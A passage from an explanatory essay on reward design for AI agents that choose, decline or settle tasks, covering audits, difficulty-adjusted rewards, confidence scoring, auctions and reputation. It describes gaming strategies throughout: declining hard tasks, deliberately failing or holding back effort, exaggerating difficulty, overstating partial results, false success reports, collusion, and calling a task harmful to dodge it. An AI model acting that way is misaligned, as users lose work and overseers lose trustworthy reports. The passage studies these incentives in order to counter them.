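The simplest change is to count every offered task in the denominator. B completes 51 of the 100 reference tasks if it declines the hard ones and 59 if it attempts them all, so declining now lowers its score by 8 points. With a fixed list of tasks, this amounts to rewarding every success equally, so an agent with limited time still does best to start with the easy tasks. The agent can also influence which tasks people offer it. If it handles hard requests slowly, users may stop sending them, which keeps those tasks out of the denominator.

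A trainer can instead assign the tasks and allow no refusals, as in most training runs. Agents can then game the system only by manipulating the assignment, as bankruptcy attorneys did when they timed their filings to get a particular trustee. Outside training, though, random assignment makes no use of what users and agents know about who is best at which task.

### Making some declined tasks compulsory

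Random audits of declined tasks can do more than estimate competence if the agent gets paid for them. Suppose a success on a task the agent chose earns 1. When the agent declines a task, the trainer makes it compulsory with probability *q*, and a success then earns 1/*q*. If the trainer lets the refusal stand, the task earns nothing. For a task with success probability *p*, the expected reward for declining is:

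***q* × *p* × (1 / *q*) = *p***

Attempting the task voluntarily also has an expected reward of *p*, so declining gains nothing.

With *q* = 0.25, a success on a compulsory task earns 4. B has a 20% chance of succeeding on a hard task, so declining one has an expected reward of 0.25 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.2, the same as attempting it. If B declines all 40 hard tasks, it has to attempt about 10 of them, and its expected total is 59. This total matches its competence and would be the same whichever tasks it declined.

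The rule also rewards an agent for getting better at tasks it rarely attempts. Under the earlier formulas, an agent that attempted a task only 1% of the time gained almost nothing from improving at it. Under this rule, its expected reward is *p* however often it declines, so each percentage point of improvement adds 0.01 to the expected reward.

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues prove a similar result for experts who advise on a decision. In their example, a manager will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish a project on time. Current forecasts are 60% for the first developer and 80% for the second. An expert who thinks the first developer's chance is really 70% can earn money for that correction only if the manager hires the first developer, so the expert has a reason to pretend that the second is incompetent. Chen and colleagues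 remove this incentive by having the manager choose at random, with any probabilities above zero, and dividing the expert's score by the probability of the choice. They also prove that no scoring rule can guarantee honesty if an option has no chance of being chosen, so the manager must sometimes hire the developer who looks worse.

### What the audits cost

The audit rule makes B indifferent between attempting and declining hard tasks, so if B already has a habit of declining them, it has no reason to stop. A small bonus for voluntary attempts would give B a reason to stop declining.

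Any deduction for attempting a task makes declining worth more than volunteering. If each attempt reduces B's reward by 0.1, a voluntary attempt at a hard task is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, but declining is worth 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.175, because B usually avoids the deduction. To make the two options equal again, the trainer has to multiply deductions and penalties on compulsory tasks by 4 as well.

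The reward also becomes noisier. On a hard task, its standard deviation is 0.4 if B attempts voluntarily and 0.87 if B declines. With *q* at 1%, a compulsory success would earn 100, and the standard deviation when B declines would be about 4.5. Raising *q* reduces this noise but wastes more work. Even at 25%, B fails about 8 of its 10 compulsory attempts. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes the same drawbacks for decisions based on expert advice. It proposes scoring the experts against a separate signal, such as the decision maker's own information, so that nobody has to pick a bad option. This works only if the experts can't collude with whoever supplies the signal.

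Some training algorithms would distort the audit rule. DeepSeek's algorithm divides each score by the standard deviation of its group, and a reward of 4 increases that standard deviation, shrinking its own score. If 15 of 16 runs attempt a task with a 20% chance of success and one declines, the declining run's score should average zero but instead averages about −0.27. A trainer who used the audit rule would have to leave out the division.

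The most serious weakness is that audits assume agents work equally hard on compulsory and voluntary attempts, yet a compulsory success earns four times as much. Suppose B can raise its chance on a hard task from 20% to 30% with extra work, which it counts as a loss of 0.2 in reward. The extra work is worthwhile when a success earns 4, but not when it earns 1. With a 25% chance of an audit, declining is worth 0.25 × (0.3 × 4 − 0.2) = 0.25, against 0.2 for a voluntary attempt. B therefore gains by declining the task and working hard only if it is audited.

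### Adjusting the reward for difficulty

A trainer can also let agents choose freely but change what a success is worth. Suppose the average success rate is 87.5% on each easy task and 30% on each hard one, the averages for agents A and B. The expected rewards per attempt are:

| Reward | A, easy | A, hard | B, easy | B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per success | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Result minus the task's average | +0.025 | +0.10 | −0.025 | −0.10 |
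| 1 per success, divided by the task's average | 1.03 | 1.33 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

When the trainer compares results only within the same task, easy tasks no longer bring more reward just for being easy, and A gets more reward on the hard ones. B is below average on both kinds, so it does best to decline every task unless a refusal counts as a failure. An agent can exploit this rule by looking for tasks that its rivals do badly. If the trainer compares the agent with its own past results instead, the agent can deliberately do badly at first and then improve.

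In this example, giving more reward for harder tasks produces a sensible division of labor. With limited time, A would choose hard tasks and B easy ones. But an agent then gains by making a task look hard. A coding agent could describe a simple bug as a deep one, much as a proposer in self-play can earn reward for an ambiguous question. If the reward rises after each failed attempt, the agent could also let a few attempts fail first.

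Basing rewards on a measure of difficulty that the agent can't influence would help. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty by the average time human experts needed for each of 753 search and coding tasks. The success rates of all four models they tested fell steadily as this time increased. An agent could still look for tasks that are slow for people but easy for software. Difficulty also isn't the same as value, so this reward might lead an agent to solve hard problems that nobody needs solved.

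### Scoring the agent's own forecast

Another approach is to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed and reward it for an accurate estimate. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence after each answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the model honestly reports its chance *p* of being right, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Damani and colleagues prove that honest confidence maximizes the expected reward for any answer, and that the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

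The method worked well on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46.

Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score gives a model an incentive to fail deliberately whenever its chance of success is below about 65%. A model with a 20% chance of being right, for example, expects about −0.30 for an honest attempt, but could get almost 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating almost no confidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed models failing deliberately and selectively on practical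 datasets when the reward allowed it. Doubling the weight of the Brier score creates the same incentive when the chance of success is below 50%.

Tan and colleagues show that the sound formulas all work like an exam with an unknown penalty. Suppose a model states 70% confidence and the trainer then draws a threshold at random. If the threshold is below 70%, the answer counts, and the penalty for failure is set so that a model with exactly that threshold's confidence would expect to score 0. Otherwise the model gets 0, as if it had declined. If the model overstates its confidence, it can be committed to answers with a negative expected score. If it understates its confidence, it can miss answers with a positive one. The formulas differ in how often they draw each threshold, and some add a fixed bonus for being right.

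Such a reward removes the gain from declining, because an honest attempt never has a negative expected reward. An agent with limited attempts still gains by choosing easy tasks, since the expected reward, *p*², is 0.72 for B at a success rate of 85% and 0.04 at 20%.

A reward for accurate forecasts alone would be worse. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and is scored on predicting its result. If the best action has four equally likely outcomes, an honest forecast for it scores 0.25 on average, while a forecast for an action that is certain to turn out badly scores 1, so the expert prefers to recommend the bad action. An agent under the same rule would choose tasks it was sure to fail as readily as tasks it was sure to complete.

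### Paying for what the user gains

Oesterheld and Conitzer's remedy is to give or sell the expert a share in the project. They prove that every rule that reliably leads the expert to recommend the best action has essentially this form. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) similarly find that a decision maker doesn't need to choose at random when asking one expert for a recommendation instead of forecasts for every option.

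If an agent can settle, a partial result should therefore earn what it is worth to the user. Suppose half a bug fix earns a coding agent 0.5 but is worth only 0.2 to the user. If the agent has a 40% chance of completing the full fix, it settles, although continuing would be worth 0.4 to the user on average. If the half fix earned 0.2, the agent would continue.

The agent can then gain by making a partial result look more valuable than it is. Su points out that an agent rewarded for its own unverified claims does best by always reporting success, so the valuation has to come from the user or from a test the agent doesn't control. In Su's simulation, a set of measures including audits and rewards for verified results cut the rate of gaming from 0.333 to 0.115. This is weak evidence about real models because the simulated agents were designed to respond to incentives.

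### Auctions for tasks

When several agents are available, a buyer can ask them to compete. The simplest method is to pick the agent that states the highest chance of success and pay it a fixed sum if it succeeds. Porter, Ronen and colleagues note in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (2013) that if attempts cost nothing, every agent would claim to be certain of success.

In their auction, each agent reports its cost and its chance of success. The buyer picks the agent with the highest expected net value, which is the task's value times the chance of success, minus the cost. The winner receives the task's full value if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Either way, it pays the buyer the runner-up's expected net value. Their example is a task worth 210:

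| Agent | Cost | Chance of success | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| Second | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| Third | 60 | 90% | 129 |

The third agent wins. It receives 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails, so it expects to earn 19 after its cost, which equals its lead over the second agent. If its real chance of success were 70% and it claimed 90%, it would lose 23 on average.

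This removes the special appeal of easy tasks, because an agent earns only what it adds over the next best agent. If a task is worth 1 and attempts cost nothing, A expects to earn 0.05 on an easy task, where B is nearly as good, and 0.20 on a hard one. The auction also leaves a task unassigned if no agent's expected net value is positive.

But the payments and fines can be large. Porter and colleagues also prove that when one task can't start until another is finished, no auction can always find the best assignment, make honest reporting each agent's best strategy and protect both sides from losses. Agents can also collude. For example, if the second agent had the same owner as the third and bid low, the third would keep more of the value.

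Agents in this auction must judge their own chance of success accurately as well as report it honestly. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014), which extends the auction, assumes that each contractor knows this chance. The models that Barkan and colleagues offered programming contracts were all overconfident, and the most overconfident agent would often win this auction and then lose money.

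In an auction designed by Alazraki and colleagues, four Qwen3 models of different sizes each bid a short plan for the task rather than a probability. The estimated cost depends on the model's price and the length of its plan. The estimated value depends on how varied the plan's wording is and on scores from all four models, including the bidder. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins, but before the winner is final, cheaper models can revise their losing bids after seeing plans from similar past auctions.

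The auction reduced use of the largest model by 52% and total cost by 35%. It also had a higher success rate than the largest model, with 67.3% against 63.8% on search tasks and 61.1% against 58.4% on coding tasks. Methods that assigned tasks from their descriptions alone never beat the largest model overall. Most of the gain remained without the revised bids.

These results show that plans contain useful information about which model will succeed, at least for models up to 32 billion parameters. The bidders got no reward for winning, so the results don't show whether the auction would withstand gaming. A model trained to win could write short plans with unusual wording and give its own plans the highest scores, and the auction would not penalize it for failing afterwards.

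### Reputation

Buyers who can't judge an agent's ability face adverse selection. According to *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025), these buyers may pay less and adopt new agents slowly, which gives those agents fewer chances to learn. Reputation can help by making past performance public.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulated a market in which agents had hidden skills and a public reputation for each type of job. In each round, an agent could bid for jobs or train. The average benefit to clients was 0.31 on the paper's scale with a flat fee, and 0.66 when pay also depended on the quality of the work. Publishing the winning bids lowered prices from 71% of the client's budget to 61%, and agents trained less. With only one type of job, a few agents dominated the market, because software can do many jobs at once.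 With 64 types, agents could specialize, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, fell from 0.70 to 0.24.

Reputation in this market is an average of an agent's results on the jobs it won, weighted toward recent jobs. An agent could therefore raise its reputation by bidding only on easy jobs within a type. With the weights from one of the simulations and a market average of 50%, ten perfect results would raise an agent's reputation from 50% to about 85%. Chiu and colleagues don't study this kind of gaming. In their main experiments, performance depends on the agent's skill at a type of job, and jobs of the same type don't vary in difficulty. A real market would need to adjust reputations for difficulty or include results from jobs the agent didn't choose.

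### When agents should be free to choose

Declining tasks, specializing and settling early can each be the right decision, and a rule that prevents them in those cases makes results worse. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of tasks in their own field and 40% in the other's. Out of 100 tasks, they would complete 65 on average if tasks were assigned at random and 90 if each agent kept to its own field. Alazraki and colleagues found a milder version of this, in which their largest model was best overall but failed some tasks that smaller ones completed, because it relied on memory instead of its tools, overcomplicated simple problems or skipped basic checks.

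B may also be right to decline hard tasks. If a success is worth 1 to the user and a failure loses 0.5, each of B's attempts at a hard task is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 on average. Forcing B to attempt all 40 would reduce the total value to the user by 8, and auditing a quarter of them would reduce it by about 2. The audit rule gives B no reason to prefer the right decision. A penalty for failure equal to the user's loss does, because declining then raises B's reward by as much as it benefits the user. The rules should remove gains that the user doesn't share, such as the 26 points that declining adds to B's success rate.

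The audit rule would be dangerous for harmful tasks because it would force the agent to attempt some that it had rightly refused and give it four times the usual reward for succeeding. Trainers would have to exempt these tasks, and an agent could then avoid a difficult task by calling it harmful. Reviewers could check a sample of refusals without making the agent attempt the tasks, as Japan's citizen commissions did with prosecutors' decisions not to charge.

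When an agent declines a software task, the user can give it to someone else while the evaluator makes the agent attempt a copy in a closed test environment, a compromise that isn't possible in surgery. The audit uses only computing time, and the user still benefits from the agent's judgment about which tasks to decline. But the agent needs some reward for succeeding on the copy, or it has no reason to try.
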